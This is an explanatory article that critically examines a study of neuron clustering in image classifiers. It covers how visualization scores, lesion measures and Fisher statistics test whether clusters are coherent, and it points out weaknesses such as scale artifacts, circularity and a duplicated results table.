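In the table, sixteen orthogonal neurons with weights of length 4 score 16, the same as sixteen identical neurons with weights of length 1. The orthogonal neurons reach only a quarter of what they could reach separately, but their larger weights make up for it.

The scale of a neuron's activation in a ReLU network is also arbitrary. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 and the next layer multiplies it by 2, so it contributes 6. If we multiply the neuron's incoming weights and its constant by 4 and divide its outgoing weight by 4, the activation becomes 12 and the outgoing weight 0.5, but the contribution is still 6. *Learning Representations for Automatic Colorization* (2016) gives the general formula for rescaling a layer this way. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) rescales the weights of the image classifier VGG-19 so that every channel has a mean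 activation of 1, without changing the network's output.

Rescaling neurons changes a group's raw visualization score but not the neurons' features. Two networks can therefore produce identical outputs for every image and still have different scores for the same group, so the raw score can't measure only what the neurons detect.

### One dominant neuron

A single responsive neuron can produce most of a group's score. Take three orthogonal neurons with weight vectors of length 10, 1 and 1. The image that maximizes their summed activation is almost exactly the first neuron's preferred pattern, and the activations are about 9.9, 0.1 and 0.1, for a score of 10.1. Three identical neurons with weight vectors of length 3 each have an activation of 3, for a score of only 9, so the incoherent group scores higher than the coherent one.

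Absolute values are at least better than squares here. If the program maximized the sum of squared activations, as DeepDream does, the incoherent group would score 100 and the coherent one 27.

### Suppression counts as excitation

The last row of the table contains eight neurons and their exact opposites. Any image that gives each neuron in one set an activation of 1 gives each neuron in the other −1. A plain sum would be zero for every image, but the sum of absolute values for this image is 16, as high as for 16 identical neurons.

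Hod and colleagues want this result, since they count opposites as coherent. Their clustering also ignores sign, because it connects neurons by either the absolute values of the weights between them or the squared correlation of their activations. It may well put opposites in the same cluster, and a score that penalized opposites would then give the algorithm a lower score for doing what they intended.

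However, absolute values make the optimized image harder to interpret. Suppose a group consists of car detectors that reach 8 on a picture full of wheels and windows, but −12 on a picture full of fur. Optimization will favor the fur picture, and a viewer may conclude that the group detects fur. After ReLU, every neuron in the group would pass zero to the next layer on this image.

Constants can also inflate the score. If black pixels are zeros, a first-layer neuron whose constant is −5 has an absolute pre-ReLU activation of 5 on a completely black image. Two such neurons have a combined score of 10 on that image, even if they have no feature in common.

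### What a comparison with random groups can fix

Hod and colleagues compare each cluster's score with those of random groups of the same size from the same layer, rather than treating the raw score as evidence by itself. This controls for size, since a larger group has more activations to add up. It also controls for depth. In VGG-19, for instance, each pooling layer halves the width and height of the grids, so a channel after pooling has a quarter as many positions to add up.

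Comparing the cluster with random groups also helps with the dog and the car. If almost any set of features in a layer can fit into one picture, random groups will score well too, and the cluster has to score higher than they do.

But random groups with the same size and layer as a cluster can still differ from it in the scale of their neurons' activations. If an algorithm grouped the most responsive neurons in a layer, their cluster would beat most random groups even if the neurons had nothing else in common. Clustering by weights could do this, because rescaling a neuron changes the strength of its connections. Clustering by activations is less likely to, because it uses Spearman correlation, which depends only on how a neuron's activations rank across images. Multiplying them all by 4 leaves the ranking unchanged.

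Since each neuron belongs to exactly one cluster, collecting responsive neurons in some clusters leaves weaker ones for the others. The inflated and depressed scores would then roughly balance in a simple average. But Hod and colleagues' main test is more sensitive to unusually high cluster scores than to unusually low ones, so a mixture of the two could look like coherence.

Dominant neurons cause a similar problem, mainly in small groups. A layer of 512 neurons might have one that responds far more strongly than the rest, in a cluster of three. The study draws 19 random groups for each cluster. There is about an 89% chance that none of the 19 contains the dominant neuron, and then the cluster will probably score higher than all of them. One neuron can raise the score of only one cluster, but anyone who uses the scores to choose clusters for closer study would be likely to choose that one.

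### Possible repairs

The most direct repair is to divide each neuron's response by its own maximum before adding:

N(c) = max<sub>x</sub> (1/n) Σ<sub>i∈c</sub> |a<sub>i</sub>(x)| / M<sub>i</sub>

This score runs from 0 to 1. In the linear case, identical neurons get 1 and sixteen orthogonal neurons get 0.25, regardless of the length of their weights. The group with weights of length 10, 1 and 1 drops to 0.58.

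Dividing by M<sub>i</sub> requires an extra search for every neuron, although a researcher could reuse the result for every group that contains that neuron. A search that stops too early would underestimate M<sub>i</sub> and make the group look more coherent than it is. Division also gives a nearly dead neuron, one that hardly responds to anything, as much influence as any other.

Parts of this idea have precedents. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) divides the response by a constant based on an estimate of its range. For a template that scores simple image descriptors, the estimate comes from feeding in white noise. This is meant to keep the response and the penalties on the image at comparable sizes, so that the same settings work for different targets. The rescaling of VGG-19 also puts neurons on a common scale, but for generating textures.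 Neither work compares the coherence of groups, and Hod and colleagues report only unnormalized scores. Dividing by each neuron's maximum is therefore a suggestion that is apparently untested for this purpose.

Another option is to replace the plain sum. *The Mind's Eye* (2021) adds a term to activation maximization that pulls the activations towards target values. It builds the targets from the ten examples nearest the centre of a cluster of activation patterns, giving closer examples more weight. A neuron that far exceeds its target would lower the objective, which should make it harder for one neuron to dominate. However, the method is meant to produce images, and a good match would show that an image can reproduce a known pattern of activations, not that the neurons detect related features.

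Some simpler checks, also only suggestions, would need no new objective. A researcher could report the largest neuron's share of each score, which would be 98% for the group with activations of 9.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Counting the negative activations would show whether the picture excites the group or suppresses it. Subtracting each neuron's activation on a blank image would remove much of the effect of constants.

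A researcher could also test directly how much scale matters by keeping the clusters and random groups fixed, rescaling every neuron in the ReLU network to a mean activation of 1, and computing the scores again. The rescaling would not change how the network classifies any image. If a cluster no longer beat its random groups, its advantage must have depended on the scale of its neurons.

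## How is a group's score compared with chance?

Hod and colleagues group neurons by treating the network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and each edge has a non-negative weight giving the strength of the link between two neurons. An algorithm then divides the graph into clusters.

They set the edge strengths in two ways. The first uses only the weights, so it requires no images. In a fully connected network, the edge strength between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight between them. In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights (nine for a 3-by-3 filter) links a channel to a channel in the next layer, and the edge strength is the sum of their absolute values.

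The other way uses activations. The team run the network on a set of validation images and weight the edge between two neurons by the squared Spearman correlation of their pre-ReLU activations. These edges aren't limited to neighbouring layers, so the graph is much denser.

In the weight-based graph, two neurons in the same layer never share an edge. They are grouped in the same cluster if they connect strongly to the same neurons in the layers before and after. This makes it plausible that they respond to related features but doesn't guarantee it, because the edges ignore the signs of the weights. For example, a neuron with incoming weights of 1 and 1 has the same incoming edges as one with weights of 1 and −1, but the first adds its two inputs while the second takes their difference, and their weight vectors are orthogonal.

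### Cutting the graph

Simply minimizing the total strength of the severed edges doesn't work well, because the cheapest cut often just splits off a single weakly connected neuron. The algorithm therefore aims for a low normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut(X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>k</sub>) = ½ Σ<sub>i</sub> W(X<sub>i</sub>, rest) / vol(X<sub>i</sub>)

Here W(X<sub>i</sub>, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave cluster X<sub>i</sub>. A neuron's degree is the total strength of its edges, and vol(X<sub>i</sub>) is the sum of the degrees in the cluster. Each fraction is therefore the share of a cluster's connections that lead out of it.

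For example, a network might have neurons a and b in one layer and c and d in the next. Edges a–c and b–d have strength 4, and a–d and b–c have strength 1, so every neuron has degree 5. Splitting the network into {a, c} and {b, d} cuts edges with total strength 2, and each cluster has volume 10, so the n-cut is ½ × (2/10 + 2/10) = 0.2. Splitting it into {a, d} and {b, c} gives 0.8, and separating the two layers gives 1.

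Finding the best n-cut is NP-hard, so Hod and colleagues use spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem:

1. Put the edge strengths in a matrix W and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute L = D − W.
2. Solve Lu = λDu and keep the k solutions u with the smallest λ, where k is the number of clusters wanted.
3. Each solution assigns one number to every neuron. Treat a neuron's k numbers as its coordinates.
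4. Group neurons with nearby coordinates, using the standard k-means algorithm.

In the four-neuron network, the first solution gives every neuron the same value, with λ = 0. The second, with λ = 0.4, gives a and c the value 1 and b and d the value −1. The coordinates are then (1, 1) for a and c and (1, −1) for b and d, so k-means finds the best split. In a large network the coordinates are less cleanly separated, and the result is not guaranteed to be close to the best possible cut.

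The team use 16 clusters for small and mid-sized networks and 32 for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They cluster either the whole network or one layer at a time. In network-wide clustering, they divide a single graph of the network into clusters, then split each cluster by layer into subclusters. In layer-wise clustering, they use only a layer's connections to adjacent layers, and produce as many groups per layer as in the network-wide version. Combining these two scopes with the two kinds of edge gives four ways to cluster each network.

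### Do the clusters exist?

Spectral clustering returns k clusters from any graph, even one with random edges. So it makes sense to check whether the network's connections form clusters before asking what those clusters do.

Filan describes experiments, first published in 2021, that compare the n-cut of a trained network with the n-cuts of shuffled copies. Shuffling the entries of each weight matrix keeps the weights but randomizes their arrangement. Trained networks were often more clusterable (had a lower n-cut) than their shuffled copies, and typically more clusterable than networks with freshly initialized weights. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a precursor of these experiments, reported similar results for fully connected networks that had been pruned, meaning that many of their weights were set to zero. For pruned networks, Filan also used a shuffle that leaves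 the zeros in place, because the pattern of missing connections could produce clusters by itself.

A network can have a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies and still have most of its connections running between clusters. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) adapted the clustering method to single layers and measured the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters. With two clusters, a random division gives 0.5. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they got only 0.6, and they call the clusters "highly enmeshed". Casper and colleagues describe image classifiers as often highly clusterable. The two descriptions don't strictly conflict, because the measures differ, but the 0.6 is probably more relevant to anyone hoping to study one cluster while ignoring the others.

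Golechha and colleagues also trained networks to keep their clusters separate, but these clusters didn't specialize in particular tasks any more than those in ordinary networks. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) likewise warns that modularity in graph theory differs in important ways from modularity in engineering, where each module has a function.

### Nineteen random groups

Hod and colleagues call each subcluster from the clustering a true subcluster, and rank its visualization score among those of its 19 random subclusters. They leave out subclusters that consist of one neuron or a whole layer. (A whole layer has no alternative of the same size.)

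If clustering were no better than drawing neurons at random, the true subcluster would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places and would come first 5% of the time. In a network with 200 subclusters, about ten would rank first by chance, so a first place isn't much evidence about any one subcluster. The ranking also doesn't show how much better the first-place group scored than the second.

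More random groups would give finer ranks, but every group needs its own optimized image. A mid-sized network with 208 subclusters would already need 4,160 images for each way of clustering it.

The team convert rank r, where 1 is the highest score, into a centred percentile:

p = (r − 0.5) / 20

First place gives a percentile of 0.025, second place 0.075, and last place 0.975, so low percentiles indicate coherence. Subtracting 0.5 from the rank puts each percentile in the middle of its twentieth of the range, which makes the average under chance exactly 0.5.

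### The Fisher statistic

A network has many subclusters, and the team want one number for all of them. They use a method devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher for combining the results of several tests. For n subclusters, the Fisher statistic is

F = −(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>

The logarithm makes low percentiles count heavily. First place contributes 3.69, tenth place 0.74 and last place 0.03. F therefore ranges from 0.03, when every subcluster comes last, to 3.69, when every one comes first.

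If percentiles could take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the average of −ln p would be the integral of −ln p from 0 to 1, which is exactly 1. But here only 20 values are possible, and the average is

(1/20) × (−ln 0.025 − ln 0.075 − … − ln 0.975) ≈ 0.98

About nine-tenths of the gap between 1 and 0.98 comes from first place, which covers values of p from 0 to 0.05. Over that interval, −ln p rises without limit as p approaches zero and averages about 4.00, whereas the centred percentile of 0.025 gives 3.69. This difference is divided by 20 when the ranks are averaged.

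Suppose a network has only four subclusters, which come first, third, tenth and last. Their percentiles are 0.025, 0.125, 0.475 and 0.975, and

F = (3.69 + 2.08 + 0.74 + 0.03) / 4 ≈ 1.63

This is well above 0.98, although one of the four groups is ordinary and another is worse than every random group. A network's best groups raise F a lot, while its worst groups hardly lower it. Even if only three groups in ten came first and the other seven came last, F would be 1.12.

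### From the statistic to a p-value

With only four subclusters, a value of 1.63 could easily be luck. Fisher's method tests for this, and *Multiple testing* (2026) gives the short proof. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that −ln p exceeds t is the probability that p is below e<sup>−t</sup>, which is e<sup>−t</sup>. So −ln p has an exponential distribution, and doubling it gives a chi-squared variable with 2 degrees of freedom. Adding n independent variables of this kind gives 2nF, which under chance therefore has a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom.

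In the example, 2nF is about 13.1 with 8 degrees of freedom. Chance would produce a value at least this high about 11% of the time, so the p-value is 0.11. Forty subclusters with the same mix of ranks would also have F = 1.63, but the p-value would be about 0.0003.

The proof assumes that percentiles vary continuously, but in the study they can take only 20 values. For a single subcluster, this can make the p-value too small, because first place would get 0.025 even though it happens 5% of the time by chance. Centred percentiles are mid-p-values, however, and *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (2015) proves that Fisher's method is conservative when it combines a large number of these, meaning that it produces fewer false positives than it is supposed to. Hod and colleagues also describe their test as conservative.

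Independence is a more serious assumption. According to *Multiple testing*, Fisher's method often produces too many false positives when the p-values are positively dependent, meaning they tend to be low together. In simulations, *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) found that even mild dependence greatly raised the false-positive rate of a test on mid-p-values that requires independence. Subclusters of one network are unlikely to be fully independent. Within a layer, a neuron assigned to one group is unavailable to the others, which could make the groups' scores negatively correlated. Across layers, subclusters from the same cluster feed into one another, which could make their scores positively correlated.

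It isn't clear which effect is larger. One could find out by dividing each layer at random into groups of the same sizes as the true subclusters, computing F for the whole division, and repeating this many times. The spread of the results would show how much F varies by chance with the dependence included. Hod and colleagues don't report such a check, which would take a lot of computing.

The team trained five networks for each small and mid-sized design and averaged their Fisher statistics. They also averaged the five p-values and compared the result with the Bates distribution, the distribution of the mean of independent numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the five p-values average 0.2, for example, the combined p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008, which is the probability that five such numbers average 0.2 or less.

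The Bates method is less sensitive to one extreme result than Fisher's method is. If one network has a p-value of 10<sup>−10</sup> and the other four have 0.5, the Bates method gives a combined p-value of 0.225, while Fisher's method would give about one in seven million. One exceptional network therefore can't make a design significant, although a few exceptional groups can make a network significant.

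The study includes dozens of these tests, and some would be significant by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, here to 5%. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and uses as the cutoff the last one that satisfies p<sub>j</sub> ≤ 0.05 × j/m, where j is its rank. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.6, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three are significant. In the study the cutoff was 0.025. Hod and colleagues note that the procedure relies on independent experiments, but they apply it to several measures and four clusterings of the same networks, so the 5% is best treated as approximate.

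### How large is the difference?

A small p-value can come from a tiny advantage that appears in many groups. The team therefore also report an effect measure, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. For each subcluster they compute

2x / (x + μ)

where x is the true subcluster's score and μ is the mean score of its random subclusters. They then average over all subclusters. The result lies between 0 and 2, and 1 means no difference. They chose this over the simpler ratio x/μ because μ can be zero for some of their other measures.

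For one subcluster with effect measure e, the ratio x/μ is e/(2 − e):

| Effect measure | True score relative to the random mean |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 times |
| 0.90 | 0.82 times |
| 1.00 | equal |
| 1.05 | 1.11 times |
| 1.38 | 2.2 times |
| 1.50 | 3 times |

When the effect measure is near 1, the percentage difference in scores is about twice the measure's distance from 1, so 1.05 means roughly 10% above random. This approximation fails for larger values. For 1.38, it gives 1.76 times the random mean, but the correct figure is 2.2 times.

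The conversion is only a rough guide for a whole network, because the network's effect measure is an average over subclusters that may differ widely. For example, a subcluster that scores three times the random mean has an effect measure of 1.5, and one that scores a third of the random mean has 0.5, so the two average 1.

Each effect measure has a standard error, and the team highlight values more than two standard errors from 1 in the direction of specialization. Filan explains that the standard errors treat each value as an estimate of the average over all networks that the same training could produce. For ImageNet, however, the study has only one network of each design, which isn't enough to show how much the result varies between training runs.

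### When the two statistics disagree

Suppose the four subclusters that came first, third, tenth and last in the earlier example have scores of 110, 105, 100 and 40, and the random mean is 100 each time. Their effect measures are then 1.05, 1.02, 1.00 and 0.57, which average 0.91. The Fisher statistic of 1.63 suggests that the network has unusually coherent groups, while the effect measure suggests that its groups are less coherent than random ones.

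Both are right, because two of the groups did better than most random groups, and one did so badly that it pulled the average below 1. Hod and colleagues count such a case as a positive result, because the clustering found some specialized groups even if the typical group isn't specialized. That makes sense for someone who wants a shortlist of groups to inspect. But the Fisher statistic alone doesn't show that the network as a whole divides into coherent parts.

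The reverse can also happen. If one subcluster in ten scores ten times the random mean, and the other nine rank tenth with scores equal to the mean, the effect measure is 1.08 but F is only 1.04, close to chance. A subcluster that ranks first adds 3.69 to the sum whether its score leads by 1% or by a factor of ten.

### Three companion measures

The team put three other measures through the same comparison with random groups. One of them uses the optimized image again. They feed a subcluster's feature visualization into the network and compute the entropy of the class probabilities q<sub>k</sub> that come out:

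H = −Σ<sub>k</sub> q<sub>k</sub> ln q<sub>k</sub>

Entropy is 0 if the network is certain of one class, 0.69 if two classes are equally likely, and 2.30 if all ten classes of a dataset are equally likely. Low entropy suggests that the group is coherent with respect to a class label, so for this measure, unlike the others, an effect below 1 favours the true subclusters. But high entropy doesn't show that a group is incoherent. A group of wheel detectors might have high entropy because an image full of wheels could be a car or a truck.

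The other two measures come from lesions, a term borrowed from neuroscience. The team sets all weights into and out of a subcluster to zero and tests the network again. The drop in accuracy is their measure of importance. Sometimes the network does better without the subcluster, which makes the drop negative, and the team then enters zero in the effect measure.

They also compute the drop in accuracy separately for each class and subtract the smallest drop from the largest. This class range is meant to show whether a group matters more for some labels than for others. Suppose there are three classes of equal size, and removing one group lowers accuracy on them by 30, 2 and −1 percentage points, while removing another lowers it by 10, 11 and 10. Both groups have an importance of 10.3 points, but their class ranges are 31 and 1.

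The class range also depends partly on the group's importance. Even if all of a group's neurons respond only to trucks, removing them may change nothing because other neurons may be able to perform the same function, in which case the group's range is zero.

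## What did the experiments on image classifiers find?

Hod and colleagues tested image classifiers of three sizes. The smallest classify handwritten digits from MNIST. Some are fully connected, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and the others are convolutional, with three layers of 64 channels each. The mid-sized networks are VGGs, plain stacks of convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10. The team trained five copies of each of these designs. For ImageNet, they used one pretrained copy each of VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-18, a network in which some connections skip layers.

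The team clustered every network in all four ways (by weights or activations, across the whole network or by layer) and made the optimized images with Lucid, a feature-visualization package. Lucid adjusted pixels directly, with no penalty on the image. It applied random shifts and rescaling, plus rotation and padding on ImageNet. Each search ran for only 100 steps, compared with 2,560 in the standard recipe, so many of the images were probably still improving when it ended. The random groups got the same 100 steps, so this needn't bias the comparison, but it would if activation rose faster for some kinds of group than for others.

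The team tested ResNet-18 only by deleting groups of neurons and did not compute visualization scores for it, so the evidence on coherence with input features comes from small networks and VGGs.

### The visualization scores

Each cell below gives the Fisher statistic (about 0.98 is expected by chance), then the effect measure (1 means no difference). "n.s." marks Fisher statistics that aren't significant.

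| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.32 / 1.003 | 1.21 / 1.024 | 1.34 / 1.020 | 1.36 / 1.026 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.10 (n.s.) / 0.998 | 1.02 (n.s.) / 1.004 | 1.09 (n.s.) / 0.933 | 1.05 (n.s.) / 0.925 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 / 0.871 | 1.00 (n.s.) / 1.013 | 2.34 / 1.327 | 2.67 / 1.379 |
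| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.72 / 1.043 | 1.90 / 1.076 | 1.83 / 1.066 | 1.85 / 1.056 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.91 / 1.061 | 2.23 / 1.099 | 1.87 / 1.046 | 2.01 / 1.081 |

Fifteen of the 20 Fisher statistics are significant. In 13 of those 15 cases, the effect measure is also more than two standard errors above 1.

The strongest result is for the CIFAR-10 networks, clustered by activations one layer at a time. Their Fisher statistic of 2.67 is what we would see if about 64% of the clusters ranked ahead of all 19 of their random groups, compared with 5% by chance, and the rest were spread evenly over the other ranks. The effect measure of 1.379 corresponds to a score about 2.2 times the random mean.

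On ImageNet, the clusters often beat random groups, but not by much. By the same conversion, the Fisher statistics of 1.72 to 2.23 would mean that 31% to 49% of clusters ranked first. The effect measures correspond to scores 9% to 22% above the random mean. In the fully connected MNIST networks, the advantage is at most 5%.

The p-values are a poor guide to these results. For VGG-16, clustering by weights gives fairly similar Fisher statistics for the whole network (1.72) and by layer (1.90), but the p-values are 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>−39</sup>. The chi-squared formula implies that the larger p-value comes from about 80 subclusters and the smaller one from about 330, and this difference in number explains most of the gap between the p-values.

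The results are weakest for the convolutional MNIST networks. Their Fisher statistics are close to chance, and the two effect measures for activation-based clusters are clearly below 1. Very uneven scores could produce effect measures below 1 even if the clusters scored the same as random groups on average. For example, if half the clusters scored 50% above the random mean and half scored 50% below it, their effect measures would be 1.2 and 0.67, which average 0.93.

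### A network where the two statistics disagree

When the team clustered the whole CIFAR-10 network by its weights, the Fisher statistic was 1.46, with a p-value of 7 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. The effect measure was 0.871. So an unusual number of clusters scored near the top of their comparison groups, but the typical cluster scored lower than a random group. Filan notes that this fits a U-shaped distribution, with many clusters near the top and many near the bottom.

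Some of these networks may also not have clusters in their weights. In separate experiments, Filan found that VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 without pruning were no more clusterable than newly initialized networks, and typically no more clusterable than shuffled copies of themselves. All the ImageNet networks in those experiments, including VGG-16 and VGG-19, were more clusterable than their shuffled copies. This fits the scores fairly well, since weight-based clusters did poorly on CIFAR-10, where the algorithm had little structure to find, and better on ImageNet.

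But clear structure in the weights doesn't guarantee much coherence. Filan's fully connected networks trained without a weight penalty were also reliably more clusterable than their shuffled copies, yet the weight-based clusters of such networks scored at most 5% above random in the coherence study.

The number of clusters matters too. The team chose 16 for the CIFAR-10 networks, and checked the choice by repeating the analysis with 8 and 12:

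| Clustering of the CIFAR-10 networks | 8 clusters | 12 clusters | 16 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, whole network | 1.87 / 1.011 | 1.59 / 0.959 | 1.46 / 0.871 |
| Weights, by layer | 0.83 / 0.974 | 0.96 / 0.993 | 1.00 / 1.013 |
| Activations, whole network | 2.61 / 1.345 | 2.60 / 1.363 | 2.34 / 1.327 |
| Activations, by layer | 2.72 / 1.358 | 2.73 / 1.364 | 2.67 / 1.379 |

Hod and colleagues describe the results as generally consistent. This is true for activation-based clusters, and no Fisher statistic in the table gains or loses significance. The effect measures for weight-based clusters are less stable. For the whole network, the typical cluster goes from roughly level with random groups to about 23% below them when the number of clusters doubles. The team didn't report a similar check for ImageNet.

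### Coherent in features, but not in class

The team tested in two ways whether groups of neurons matter more for some labels than for others, and found very little evidence that they do. One might expect such a difference if the neurons in a group respond to related features. For example, a group that detects fur should matter more for dogs than for trucks.

The experiments measured the entropy of the network's predictions for each optimized image, where lower is better. Clusters did significantly better than random groups in only four of 20 conditions, and one of those four p-values rounds to the cutoff. On ImageNet, all eight effect measures lie between 0.991 and 1.004, so the network's predictions were almost equally uncertain for the clusters' images and the random groups' images.

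The other measure, the class range, is the gap between the most and least affected classes when the team deletes a group. Only two of 20 conditions are significant, both for weight-based clusters on CIFAR-10. The effect measure is below 1 in all 20 conditions, so deleting a typical cluster affected the classes more evenly than deleting a random group did. Even the most significant case, with a Fisher statistic of 2.12, has an effect measure of 0.407, which corresponds to a class range about a quarter of the random mean. For VGG-16, the Fisher statistics are between 0.49 and 0.70, far below chance. A network would get about 0.49 if each of its clusters ranked 13th out of 20.

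The clusters still mattered for overall accuracy. In 19 of 20 conditions, deleting clusters caused unusually large drops in accuracy significantly more often than chance would predict, with a Fisher statistic of up to 2.54 for VGG-16. The average difference from random groups was less reliable, with only five of the 20 effect measures more than two standard errors above 1. In VGG-16, deleting a cluster typically did more damage than deleting a random group, but spread the damage more evenly over the classes.

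Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters tend to perform coherent sub-tasks that aren't specific to a class. This is plausible for early layers, where neurons detect edges and textures that help identify almost every class. Filan treats the finding as a negative result because it is hard to reconcile with the common view that neurons learn high-level features a person would recognize. At least some of those features should matter more for some classes than for others.

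Class-specific groups should be most common near the output, but the team reports these measures only for each network as a whole, so we can't tell how the results vary with depth. The entropy measure may also be too crude, because it depends on how a classifier labels an image unlike anything in its training data. Neither point explains why the clusters in VGG-16 were less class-specific than random groups.

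### A task with two halves

In the networks that add two handwritten digits, a sub-task can be unrelated to any one label. A group of neurons that reads the left digit is needed for all ten possible answers, so deleting it should reduce accuracy on all ten about equally. Its class range would be low even though its function is clear.

To picture what a cluster in the first layer responds to, Hod and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between each neuron's activation and the brightness of each pixel over all the test images, which gives one picture per neuron. Averaging the pictures in a cluster directly would make neurons with opposite responses cancel out, so they first flipped the signs of some pictures to make them agree as well as possible. They then showed each cluster's average above the averages for four random groups of the same size. With all four ways of clustering, the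 clusters were more selective for one half of the image than the random groups were.

A network can solve the task without keeping the two halves of the image separate in every layer. The team point out that it could use a layer of 100 neurons, one for each pair of digits. The neuron for "6 on the left and 7 on the right" would have a weight of 1 for each of those digits and a constant of −1, so it would output 1 if both were present and 0 if only one was. Every neuron in that layer would depend on both halves, so a clean left–right split makes sense only in earlier layers, and the team looked at the first layer.

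The comparison relies on looking at the pictures, with no score or significance test. It also uses correlations instead of activation maximization, so it doesn't show that the visualization score would pick out the same clusters.

Filan built a version of the task for convolutional networks, putting the two images in separate input channels because pooling makes a channel less sensitive to position. Networks that had to add two different digits were somewhat more clusterable than networks that received two images of the same digit. So the structure of the task seems to affect how clusterable the weights are, at least in tasks designed to test this.

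### Is the result circular?

The worry with the activation-based clusters is that a good result is unsurprising. The algorithm groups neurons whose activations are correlated, and the test then measures whether one image can excite them together.

The clustering and the visualization score overlap especially closely in convolutional networks. To cluster the channels, the team summed the absolute activations over each channel's grid and correlated these totals across a set of validation images. The visualization score is the sum of the same totals on an optimized image. A high score therefore shows mainly that channels which respond together to ordinary images can also do so for an artificial one. The clustering already selected for something close to this, though it didn't quite guarantee it.

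One exception is that the algorithm squares the correlations, so it also groups channels when one total rises as the other falls. This may even work against the clusters, because such a pair would be hard to excite at once. The absolute values in the score don't help, because each total is already positive and a fall in it lowers the score. This grouping might contribute to the low effect measures for activation-based clusters in the convolutional MNIST networks, though nobody seems to have checked.

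Clustering by weights doesn't use activations, so circularity can't explain its scores. Seven of the ten weight-based conditions are significant, and in five of those the effect measure is also clearly above 1. On ImageNet, the weight-based clusters score about as high as the activation-based ones. For VGG-19 clustered by layer, they score slightly higher, at 2.23 and 1.099 compared with 2.01 and 1.081. However, weight-based clustering might still group neurons with unusually large activations, which would raise the scores for a different reason.

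On CIFAR-10, however, the activation-based clusters score about twice the random mean, while weight-based clusters of the same networks score about 23% below the random mean for the whole network and 3% above it by layer. The study's strongest results therefore come from the method most open to the charge of circularity.

Hod and colleagues report that all the clustering methods gave similar results, with no clear difference between weights and activations. That is fair for ImageNet, but the visualization scores on CIFAR-10 differ widely. The best evidence that clustering finds coherent groups is probably the ImageNet result for weight-based clusters, where the advantage is 9% to 22%.

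### Are the clusters just duplicates?

Hod and colleagues give evidence that near-duplicate neurons aren't the only source of their results. If they were, they say, activation-based clustering should find more coherent groups than weight-based clustering, because near-duplicate neurons have highly correlated activations. It doesn't on ImageNet, but it clearly does on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 comparison supports the objection that the results come only from near-duplicates.

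They also trained a second set of CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or L2 regularization. These training methods are separate from the regularizers that keep an optimized image from filling with noise. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, which encourages a network to store the same information in several places. L2 regularization penalizes the sum of the squared weights. If two neurons are identical, a later neuron can take a weight of 0.5 from each, for a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, or a weight of 1 from just one of them, for a penalty of 1. The penalty is therefore lower when a connection is spread over duplicates. Networks trained without either method should contain fewer duplicates, and the team report that these networks had more importance and coherence in many instances.

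The tables behind this claim contain a mistake. One table is meant to show how much accuracy dropped when the team deleted groups of neurons from the unregularized networks, and another is meant to show the feature visualization scores. All 24 numbers for the unregularized networks are the same in both tables, although the two quantities are different. Filan's dissertation, which came three years after the first version of the study, repeats the same rows.

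The standard errors suggest that the duplicated rows are visualization results that someone copied into the table on deletions. The standard errors in those rows are between 0.003 and 0.007. In the regularized networks, the standard errors of the effect measures are between 0.004 and 0.011 for visualization scores and between 0.030 and 0.066 for accuracy drops.

If that is right, the scores for the two kinds of network compare as follows:

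| Clustering of the CIFAR-10 networks | With dropout and L2 | Without them (if the rows are visualization scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, whole network | 1.46 / 0.871 | 1.27 / 1.033 |
| Weights, by layer | 1.00 / 1.013 | 0.94 / 0.994 |
| Activations, whole network | 2.34 / 1.327 | 1.48 / 1.032 |
| Activations, by layer | 2.67 / 1.379 | 1.76 / 1.049 |

On this reading, the advantage of activation-based clusters shrinks from about twice the random mean to only 7% to 10% above it, roughly as one would expect if duplicates caused most of the effect. Fisher statistics of 1.48 and 1.76 are still well above chance, so the team's modest claim that redundancy isn't the *sole* cause could still be true. But these numbers would support the objection more than they would weaken it.

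The comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of duplicates anyway, because the unregularized networks were also more accurate on the test images (90.3% to 90.9%, compared with 82.8% to 86.6% for the others). And if the rows are really the results of deleting groups, the study contains no visualization scores for unregularized networks. Either way, the study doesn't rule out duplicates as the main reason for the large CIFAR-10 effect.

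A more direct test would be to find sets of neurons that have nearly identical weights within each layer, keep one from each set, and repeat the clustering and scoring. If the remaining clusters still beat random groups by a wide margin, duplicates couldn't be the explanation.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No independent team appears to have repeated the visualization-score test, even on image classifiers. The workshop paper by Casper and colleagues also concludes that networks up to ImageNet scale are often locally specialized, but the same six researchers wrote it.

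Other groups have studied related questions. *Clustering units in neural networks* treats the search for modules as a search for units that function similarly, and discusses whether to judge similarity by a unit's inputs or by its effects on later layers. Golechha and colleagues trained networks to keep their clusters apart. Neither result shows whether the original scores would be similar in networks trained by someone else.

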